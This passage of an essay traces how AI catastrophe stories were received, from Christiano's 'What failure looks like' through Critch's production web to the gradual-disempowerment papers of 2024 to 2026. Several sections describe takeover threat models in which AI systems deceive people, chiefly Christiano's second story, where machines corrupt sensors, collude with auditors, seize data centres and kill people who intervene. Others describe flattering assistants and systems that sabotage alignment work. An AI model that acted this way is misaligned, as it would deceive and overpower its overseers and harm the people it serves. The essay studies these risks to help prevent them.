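These probabilities assume that a catastrophe has happened. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. A respondent who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore have put the chance of Part I happening at a little over 1%.

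Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. About two-thirds (64%) gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, but for every scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points for each scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different answer. Few respondents were confident, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

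Opinion had moved away from the older story of sudden takeover. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for Bostrom's Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Some may still have believed in fast takeoff but decided that another catastrophe was likely to come first. By this time specialists, on average, found Christiano's scenarios roughly as credible as Bostrom's. But the researchers noted that the Superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than any of its rivals, most of which existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review.

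The survey took two of its options from the post, but its results have several limitations. Its definition of a catastrophe due to AI covers any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One commenter pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The researchers had intended to include such cases but agreed that respondents may not have realised this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Since 44% of the people they contacted did not respond, the results may overrepresent people who already found such scenarios worth thinking about.

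### From specialists to a wider audience

Scott Alexander introduced the survey to readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He credited Christiano with two separate scenarios but didn't give the post's title. He called Part I "Goodharting ourselves to death" and retold the example of reported crime with a robot policeman. He compared humanity to a mythical king who does nothing while his kingdom falls apart, because his courtiers keep telling him everything is fine.

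Alexander was surprised that respondents had not rated war and misuse above the more speculative scenarios, since people could do terrible things with AI well before superintelligence existed. He concluded that concerns had diversified a lot in a few years and that the field had no shared view of what would go wrong. Readers could learn both of Christiano's arguments from Alexander's summary without seeing the words "what failure looks like", and could later repeat them without knowing their source. Counts of links and citations don't measure this kind of influence.

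Several people also tried to make the post easier to use. In 2020, Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, published a summary that cut the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. He explained that comments often contain valuable points but are harder to cite than posts. Clarke wrote his much longer clarification the same year, and the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that converts forum posts to audio, later released a spoken version.

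In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke wrote that he sometimes wanted to send people a very short, clear summary of the post and couldn't find one, so he wrote his own. In his version, things go wrong through bad proxies, influence-seeking or, more probably, both. That people wrote so many aids to the post suggests it was being read, but also that newcomers found it hard, which is consistent with Richard Ngo's later complaint that its examples were vague.

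The post was also used in teaching. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that began in 2021, included it. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a university group organiser mentioned that it was on the group's syllabus. Courses reach people who were not on LessWrong in 2019 and who may regard the post as part of the field's basic literature from the start.

Interest continued after that, at a lower level. About four years after *What failure looks like* was published, Erich Grunewald called it a "terrific post" in a comment, and Christiano answered his question about how training selects for influence-seeking. Around the same time, another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, asked whether Christiano still considered the problems it described the most important ones if intent alignment fails, but nobody replied. The question was reasonable, because by then people were treating the post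 as a statement of Christiano's position, and he might have changed his mind.

### Did readers prefer Part II?

Shah consistently thought well of the post. Nearly two years after his newsletter, he wrote in his nomination that Part II in particular was still a good abstract description of the kind of scenario he was trying to prevent. His opinion carried some weight because many people in the field relied on his summaries, but not all the other reviewers agreed with him.

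Niplav preferred Part I. He thought something like it was already happening, as online services compete for attention and many people he knew were at least somewhat addicted to the internet. He was more sceptical of Part II because it seemed to require a lot of coordination between systems of different levels of intelligence. Each system would have a reason to turn against people before the others did, but an early attempt would also warn people of the danger. He still thought Part II held up well, partly because AI systems might find it easier than humans to cooperate. Davis didn't feel he had understood Part II on first reading, and only later recognised it as the familiar idea of an AI that behaves well until it can take over, but with many systems instead of one.

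The survey doesn't settle the matter. The medians for the two parts can't have been more than 2.5 percentage points apart, but the definitions make them difficult to compare. Someone who expected the world of Part I to end in the takeover of Part II, as Christiano did, had to count that outcome under Part II, which would have lowered the figure for Part I. But Part I required humans to lose only some of their influence, and this less demanding condition would have raised the figure. The survey does show that specialists had not forgotten Part I, at least as a possibility.

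Answering a reader's question, the researchers also said that the correlations between answers were weak. Respondents who thought Part I likely were therefore not much more inclined than others to think Part II likely. This may be partly because giving more probability to one scenario leaves less for the others. But it also suggests that specialists judged the two parts as separate ideas, even though Christiano had presented them as stages of the same process.

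The preference for Part II is clearer in the more systematic work that followed. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, made public in April 2021, sets out a six-step argument. People will be able to build capable AI systems that pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. Their power-seeking will grow until it completely disempowers humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Bad proxies could be one cause of the misalignment, but the argument doesn't include a separate scenario in which people lose control without any system seeking power.

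In November 2022 a group at the AI company DeepMind, including Shah, reached a similar position in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which accompanied a review of published threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe). The group considered misaligned power-seeking the most likely path and included flawed training objectives among the causes. It therefore kept the central idea of Part I mainly as an explanation of how AI systems might come to seek power. Christiano had come to hold roughly the same view.

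Part I also had sceptics. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, from December 2019, expressed uncertainty about why anyone should find Part I likely enough to worry about. It offered three objections, the first based on historical precedent, without claiming that any was decisive. In February 2024 another LessWrong post denied that Christiano's story describes an existential risk. Clarke had already noted that Part I needs a reason why the damage would be permanent. Power-seeking supplied that reason for researchers who wanted a complete argument for existential risk. Researchers more interested in how institutions might slowly stop serving people had less to build on, because most of the detailed technical work after 2019 was on Part II.

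## Which other gradual-failure stories circulated before 2024, and who noticed them?

Several other stories, some much older than the 2019 post, were available to researchers who wanted to know how institutions might slowly stop serving people. In most of them, competition causes the failure, but they differ in who competes and in who read them.

### Natural selection

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks sorts them into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is a sudden disaster. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation survives but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value, for example through evolution.

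*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described how competition could gradually eliminate much of what people value. If technology let people copy and redesign minds, those that devoted all their resources to work and copying themselves would multiply faster than those that also made time for love, art or play. Even consciousness might disappear if it used resources and brought no advantage. Bostrom thought preventing this would take global coordination, because any group that restrained itself alone would shrink relative to the rest.

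Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied a similar argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. Hendrycks argued that AI development has all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whichever do best. In his account, commercial and military rivalry pushes developers to give these systems more independence, and the systems best at gaining resources and influence then spread, whether or not they are good for people.

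Bostrom's 2002 paper is a founding text of research on existential risk, but some people cite it only for its definition of existential risk, so its influence doesn't show that readers noticed the whimpers. Kulveit and colleagues did pick out the slow scenario in 2025. Hendrycks's paper appeared less than two years before theirs, which is too short a gap to count as years of neglect.

### Markets and states

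In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Scott Alexander argues that a system everyone hates can persist without anyone in particular keeping it going. Each participant may see a better arrangement but would lose by adopting it alone. Alexander names this kind of trap after Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices. The EA Crux Project's unsigned report *Multipolar Trap* credits the essay with bringing the concept to the rationalist and effective altruism communities. The report is a weak source, but other evidence supports its claim. When Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described his own story of gradual failure to colleagues a few years later, more than one of them thought of Moloch.

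In "Ascended Economy?" (2016), Alexander imagined a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Turchin and Denkenberger used his term in a 2018 academic classification of AI risks and described such an economy as a product of market forces.

In February 2019, about five weeks before Christiano's post, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the person or machine that acted last. They wanted people to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions, and they called the resulting dangers "structural risks". Critch later illustrated the idea with two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if their AI detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war. More reliable detection would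 help, but the disaster also depends on the mutual threat. The term had some further use, including in a January 2022 EA Forum post that tried to clarify it and had 42 points in June 2026.

Critch and David Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject. One of the many types of risk it describes begins with unemployment. As machines take over more work, people lose their economic role and, with it, their bargaining power. Critch described this as a slippery slope that could end in extinction.

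In November 2020 Critch published a companion post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He explains at the start that he formed its views mostly while writing ARCHES. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, and it later appeared in the site's "Best of LessWrong 2020". It had 204 points in May 2024 and 208 in June 2026, so most of the voting seems to have happened early. But the post compares research areas and, as Critch said, contains no concrete extinction scenarios, so its score is poor evidence that people had noticed the argument about unemployment.

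### The production web

Critch supplied the scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he published on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors rather than a single dominant one. He called the main story the production web.

Software companies start selling a tool that analyzes a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can do nearly all their work, even settling some conflicts among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

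The most automated firms make deals faster than the others, and they increasingly trade among themselves. Some supply raw materials, construction or electricity, and a new kind of manufacturer uses robots to make almost anything. Together they no longer need anyone outside the network. One firm then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management tool. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

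Each firm now aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible. Its actual objectives lie in a large set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret, and that developers tuned for good business results when the tools were new. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts can't do much either, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content.

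Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch changed the story's details to find out which ones mattered. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Shutting the network down would mean civil war. A much faster version starts with software agents that trade in a digital currency. By early in the second year, they have begun covering the Earth with factories.

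The outcome is the same each time. Critch calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it continues after a disturbance and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who gets distracted will catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

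### Christiano's reply

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for whatever its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He therefore thought the machines in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, made the same objection.

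Critch replied with the example of a company whose automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch considered such a chief executive highly, though not perfectly, aligned because it follows the board's instructions.

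Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment. He said alignment research is meant to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while moving further from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". If each of a million steps goes right with probability 0.9999, the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he didn't think this case was borderline.

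They also disagreed about how much it costs a competitor to care about people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Critch agreed that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run, but he worried that in the early years a business culture devoted purely to power might gain a small lead inside one country, and that rival countries might copy it to keep up.

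Christiano asked why such a culture would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch answered that the parts of each society that maximise production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could. Christiano didn't see why. If American manufacturers gave their methods to Chinese rivals, they would do worse than manufacturers who sold theirs, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. The exchange on this point ended with Critch planning a new post to clear up the confusion.

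Carl Shulman objected that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. He argued that if their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about humanity's approaching extermination, leaders would learn of it and have strong reason to stop it. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that, at some point this century, at least two cultures would progressively give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

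Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as Critch first told it, because no aligned company in it makes a decision that ruins its own shareholders. The chief executive example fills this gap only by letting the company become less aligned. But the example also supports a serious point of Critch's, that knowing how to align a system doesn't guarantee anyone will do it if competition leads boards to accept worse alignment. Shulman himself thought competitive pressure was the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

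Critch and Christiano still disagreed, mostly about practical questions. Critch wanted more researchers to study how AI-equipped companies and countries could bargain with one another. He expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want their products to obey them. Christiano thought alignment research was the easiest way to reduce the danger, and that aligned AI could later help with the bargaining. They also disagreed about how reliable a system must be before companies will use it. Critch expected companies to accept any system reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which might be far less reliable than humanity needs. They left that question open, partly because much of the information about companies' plans was confidential.

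### Christiano's second story

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had written a few months earlier, and he published it a week later as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AI systems run the factories, investments and armies, and people judge the systems by results because they can no longer follow what the systems do. The early failures are easy to recognise, such as a financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.

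Developers make similar repairs to those in Part I, penalising fraud that comes to light later, installing more cameras and having other systems audit the auditors. The systems learn to make sure nobody reports a problem. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the records still look perfect. Christiano centred the story on a world where this takes about three years, which felt a bit fast to him.

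Rohin Shah covered Critch's and Christiano's stories in his newsletter on 14 April 2021 and found them quite similar. Critch presented the disaster more as a failure to coordinate, and Christiano more as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that substantially reducing either failure would make both stories much less plausible. He slightly favoured technical work on alignment, but thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than that slight advantage. Christiano distinguished the stories more sharply. He told Critch that every machine in his own story was misaligned, and that none was trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others.

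Another commenter asked Critch how the production web differed from Part I of the 2019 post, since both seemed to describe AI systems pursuing proxies that eventually diverge from what people want. A reader who already knew Part I had less reason to see the production web as a separate discovery.

### How readers received the 2021 stories

Both stories attracted attention quickly, though neither matched the 2019 post's karma. The moderators curated Critch's post, which had 271 points and 64 comments in May 2024, according to his profile page. Christiano's story had 254 points in June 2026.

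In the Annual Review of posts from 2021, Christiano's story ranked 18th and Critch's 20th out of 149. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published in February 2023, reports that 238 people voted, many more than voted on the posts of 2019. Both stories also won bronze prizes of $400. The two-place difference between them means little, because *Prizes for the 2021 Review* describes two clear leaders, six or seven posts behind them, and then a gradual decline with no obvious dividing line.

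Reviewers disagreed about Critch's post. One called it among the most important ever written on AI doom and had made everyone they mentored in alignment study it. But they doubted Critch's assumption that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Another user found the post well written but thought it distracted people from the biggest problems, which involve AI systems with goals of their own.

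The post's inbound links show when people paid attention to it. By late June 2026, GreaterWrong listed 137, including comments and some posts counted twice because they appeared on two forums. One is in a 2020 post that Critch evidently updated later. Of the others, 26 date from the last nine months of 2021, 39 from 2022, 38 from 2023, 16 from 2024, 13 from 2025 and 4 from the first half of 2026. Attention peaked within three years and had fallen by more than half before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. It did not revive afterwards, at least on the forums, although writers may have started linking to newer work that makes the same point.

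Some influential sources linked to the post, including DeepMind's review of threat models in November 2022 and the curriculum of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in March 2024. Jan Kulveit co-wrote *The self-unalignment problem*, which linked to it in April 2023, so he probably knew of the production web long before his later paper. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* also held a session on the post.

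### Better candidates for late recognition

Critch's post is a weak candidate for delayed recognition because it received plenty of attention early and less later. "Meditations on Moloch" also seems to have been well known to forum readers long before 2025.

*The Future of Human Evolution* and "Ascended Economy?" are more promising candidates for delayed recognition. Both were at least eight years old when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, and both describe an economy that continues to grow without serving people, an idea that researchers took up again in 2025. There is only a little evidence that anyone used them in the meantime. Bostrom's whimpers may also qualify, if recognition of the idea can be judged separately from the fame of the paper it appeared in. ARCHES is harder to classify, because most of the visible reaction was to its companion post.

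Some writers outside this group may have a stronger claim. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that rivals in business and war would have little choice but to hand more and more control to AI. Critch left them out of his list of forerunners, and a commenter pointed out the omission. The reviewer who praised Critch also found Critch's main insight in Eric Drexler's earlier work on AI services, but said nobody had cared about that work because it was "completely unreadable".

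None of this establishes delayed recognition. Showing that would require comparing yearly citation counts for Bostrom's two papers, ARCHES and Alexander's essays with the growth of the field. "Not assessed" in the table means that this kind of evidence is missing, not that nobody noticed the work.

| Work | Mechanism | Early notice | Later notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, whimpers (2002) | Civilisation survives but gradually loses what people value | Not assessed separately from the rest of the paper | Kulveit and colleagues cite the idea (2025) |
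| Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) | Minds that only work and multiply displace the rest | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Alexander, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) | Nobody can afford to give up a harmful practice alone | Familiar to Critch's colleagues by 2021 | Credited with spreading the concept (undated report) |
| Alexander, "Ascended Economy?" (2016) | Automated companies trade without humans | Turchin and Denkenberger use the term (2018) | Critch lists it as a forerunner (2021) |
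| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structural risk (2019) | Technology changes the incentives of everyone involved | Critch discusses it (2021) | EA Forum post clarifies the term (January 2022) |
| ARCHES (2020) | Unemployment leads by degrees to extinction | Companion post curated; in "Best of LessWrong 2020" | Companion post at 208 points (June 2026); citations not assessed |
| Critch, production web (2021) | Automated firms trade until production no longer serves people | 103 links by the end of 2023; 20th in the Review (February 2023) | 13 links in 2025, 4 in the first half of 2026 |
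| Christiano, second story (2021) | AI systems learn to prevent reports of trouble | Shah's newsletter (April 2021); 18th in the Review (February 2023) | 254 points (June 2026) |
| Hendrycks, natural selection (2023) | Competition spreads AI systems that gain influence | Not assessed | Too recent to judge |

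## What did the gradual-disempowerment work of 2024 to 2026 add?

Critch and Christiano never settled whether competition could ruin people even if their AI systems followed instructions. Starting in 2024, researchers took up the subject in academic papers, looking for the danger more in institutions than in the AI systems themselves.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (January 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

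The lesser disruptions are harms that AI ethics researchers already study, such as biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. People usually treat these harms separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that enough of them, interacting for long enough, could become an existential risk.

Her scenario, "perfect storm MISTER", is named after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It is set in 2035, when connected devices fill homes and cities. People can hardly tell fake videos from real ones. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves and stop trusting the media. Trading algorithms make markets more volatile.

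Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system has to plan any of this. A society with steadier markets and more trust might have survived the same attack.

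Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but leaves testing the idea with computer simulations to future research.

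She also wrote that the philosophical literature had not adequately represented or defended the accumulative view. She doesn't mention Christiano's 2019 post, which was nearly five years old by then, although she cites Carlsmith's report, which cites it. Their subjects do differ, since Christiano's failures come from misaligned systems and many of hers come from people misusing AI.

### Why institutions serve people

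A year later Kulveit and colleagues described a catastrophe that needs no final shock. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have always depended on human labour and thought, so they couldn't treat people too badly for long without failing themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

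AI could remove institutions' need for people, which would also weaken the controls people use deliberately, such as strikes. A strike only works if the employer needs the strikers. Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, and AI systems might pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the case to machine-learning researchers in *Position*, an eleven-page paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

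In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to paying for labour. The economy therefore consists largely of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of someone buying coffee. Many people work to supply it, and the customer can pay because she does work that someone else wants. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic but a person still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may eventually do both.

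Firms would have several reasons to switch from human workers to AI. They can copy an AI system cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people must also follow labour laws and pay social contributions that don't apply to AI. Once workers expect a job to disappear, they have less reason to train for it, which brings automation closer. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If they are right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

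"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can use these more profitably, though entertainment might still be abundant.

**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep these harmful variants going without people.

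Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

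Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and citizens can revolt as a last resort. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help to understand them.

### A state that no longer taxes wages

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, and citizens can pressure it by refusing to work or pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed people's taxes and military service.

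Now suppose AI takes over most jobs. Tax revenue from wages falls, so the government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People may be no poorer, and elections continue. But citizens depend on the state for income, and the state depends on the companies for revenue. Schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce. Ministers have more reason to listen to the companies, which can also use their wealth to influence what voters think.

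If a later government halves the payments, citizens can vote against it, but they have no labour or wage taxes to withhold. If they protest, they may face automated police. The right to vote still protects them, as long as the people or machines that run the state act on the result.

The payments were a sensible answer to unemployment, but they made people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They think the same could happen with culture. Regulating harmful AI-made material would give a government power over what its citizens see, and giving voters more power would leave it more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions.

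They therefore doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. One can also have a harmful influence on the others, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

Their main evidence about taxation comes from "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison makes it more believable that most people could lose influence, but it is weaker evidence that *everyone* could, because human rulers still control these states.

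Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and strengthening human control, for example through AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also call for research on how to align a whole civilisation of people and machines. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopt them may fall behind, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

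### How this differs from the 2019 post

| Question | Part I of the 2019 post | Part II of the 2019 post | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the AI be misaligned? | Yes, it pursues proxies | Yes, it wants influence for its own ends | Not in the narrow sense. It may faithfully serve an institution that no longer serves people |
| Must it seek power? | Not at first, though Christiano later thought this was the main way the loss would become permanent | Yes | No |
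| What drives the drift? | Training on measurable goals, and competition | Training that rewards systems for seeming to behave well | Competition to replace people, which leaves institutions with less need of them |
| What would stop it? | AI that pursues what people really want | Preventing or reliably detecting influence-seeking | Keeping human influence over institutions, probably through international coordination |

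The most important difference, in the first row, is that Kulveit and colleagues think people could solve intent alignment and still lose control. But the stories would look alike to the people living through them. In both Part I and relative disempowerment, people get richer while they understand less and less, and anyone who slows down falls behind.

The main addition is an explanation of why institutions have served people so far, which is that they needed people's work. In Part I, human reasoning can't compete with systems that pursue measurable goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that people lose influence because nobody needs their work. ARCHES had already included a version of this idea, in which people lose their bargaining power when they become unemployed. David Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and the 2025 paper. The newer work extends the argument from labour to culture and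 the state, and explains why a remedy in one area may cause trouble in another.

### Who gets the credit?

Kulveit and colleagues name many forerunners without singling out Christiano. In their survey of related work, they write that he "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely" and quote his summaries of both parts. That description fits poorly with the second summary, which ends with "sudden breakdowns". Christiano had rejected only a sudden takeover at the start.

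Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a closer match in a 2023 classification of risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which includes the "production web" from Critch's 2021 post. That post is missing from the reference list, so a reader who relied on the list would date the idea two years too late. They do cite ARCHES, as well as a 2024 post in which Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out.

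They also quote Bostrom's 2002 paper and Kasirzadeh, and cite "Ascended Economy?" twice. They leave out "Meditations on Moloch", *The Future of Human Evolution* and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risks. In their conclusion, they say they are generalising earlier research on how AI could affect single systems, giving work on economics and on machine culture as examples.

The paper was therefore not written as a sequel to the 2019 post, and the idea that it was comes largely from readers. But its authors knew the earlier debate. Kulveit had commented on the post when it was new, and in the acknowledgements they thank Carl Shulman, one of the post's most persistent critics.

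### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, but expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to keep theirs. He thinks complete disempowerment after people have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

His economic argument is that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, including the machines. If the systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because people can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax the systems' income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

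Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks. Investors may struggle to keep their share of a radically changing economy, and both property rights and taxes depend on the state. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs for the king in about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in how they raised and spent the money, but today the agency collects it only in his name. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see why AI would increase that dependence.

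Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way after seeing what had happened to other monarchs. On this view, the nearest equivalent would be AI violently taking over some countries and the others then surrendering. The royal example shows that people can own something in name without controlling it, but it offers little support for the idea that they would lose control peacefully.

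They disagreed about culture for a similar reason. Davidson thought people with money would decide which culture succeeds, since they would still be the customers. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want, and that people with almost no money already influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson replied that the comparison only partly holds, because humans would own the AI systems producing the culture.

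Davidson also thinks the problem might correct itself. A slow decline would give people time to notice and respond. If AI systems were only slightly misaligned, people could have millions of them work on improving alignment at more than 100 times human speed. He suggests that the systems would tend either to become well aligned or to be misaligned enough to make little progress. In the second case, they might be sabotaging the work, which would make this a familiar story about AI seeking power. They might also lack any motivation to help, which Davidson thinks people would probably notice. He allows, however, that moderate misalignment might persist. Shulman had similarly doubted that the world of Part I would last long.

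But when Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the threat, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. People who give AI systems more freedom get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. Eventually over 99% of the value that AI systems produce goes towards the systems' own goals, leaving little for their owners. Davidson thought this story was coherent, but he doubted that culture would change so much. He noted that radical change often happens as older generations die, and he expected people in this future to live much longer.

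### Would a loyal AI prevent it?

If every AI system faithfully acted on its user's wishes, the user could ask whether the present course would leave people powerless, and the system would answer honestly and help to change it. Christiano had argued along these lines against Critch. Davidson applies the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies, who are few in number, would have truthful advisers and could use AI to help them negotiate.

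Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI obeys. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and he expected the state and its citizens to resist that. He also thought Davidson overestimated how much leaders control large organisations, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals.

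Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Kulveit. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its users and developers, because people would voluntarily keep giving it more power.

The argument from loyal AI is strong for a user who wants the truth and is powerful enough to act on it. A less powerful user might get an accurate warning but be unable to stop without losing to competitors, like the company boards in Critch's example. Users may also want conflicting things. Davidson's flattering assistants give people what they ask for today rather than what they would want if they understood the consequences. Whether such an assistant is loyal depends on which of those wishes it should follow.

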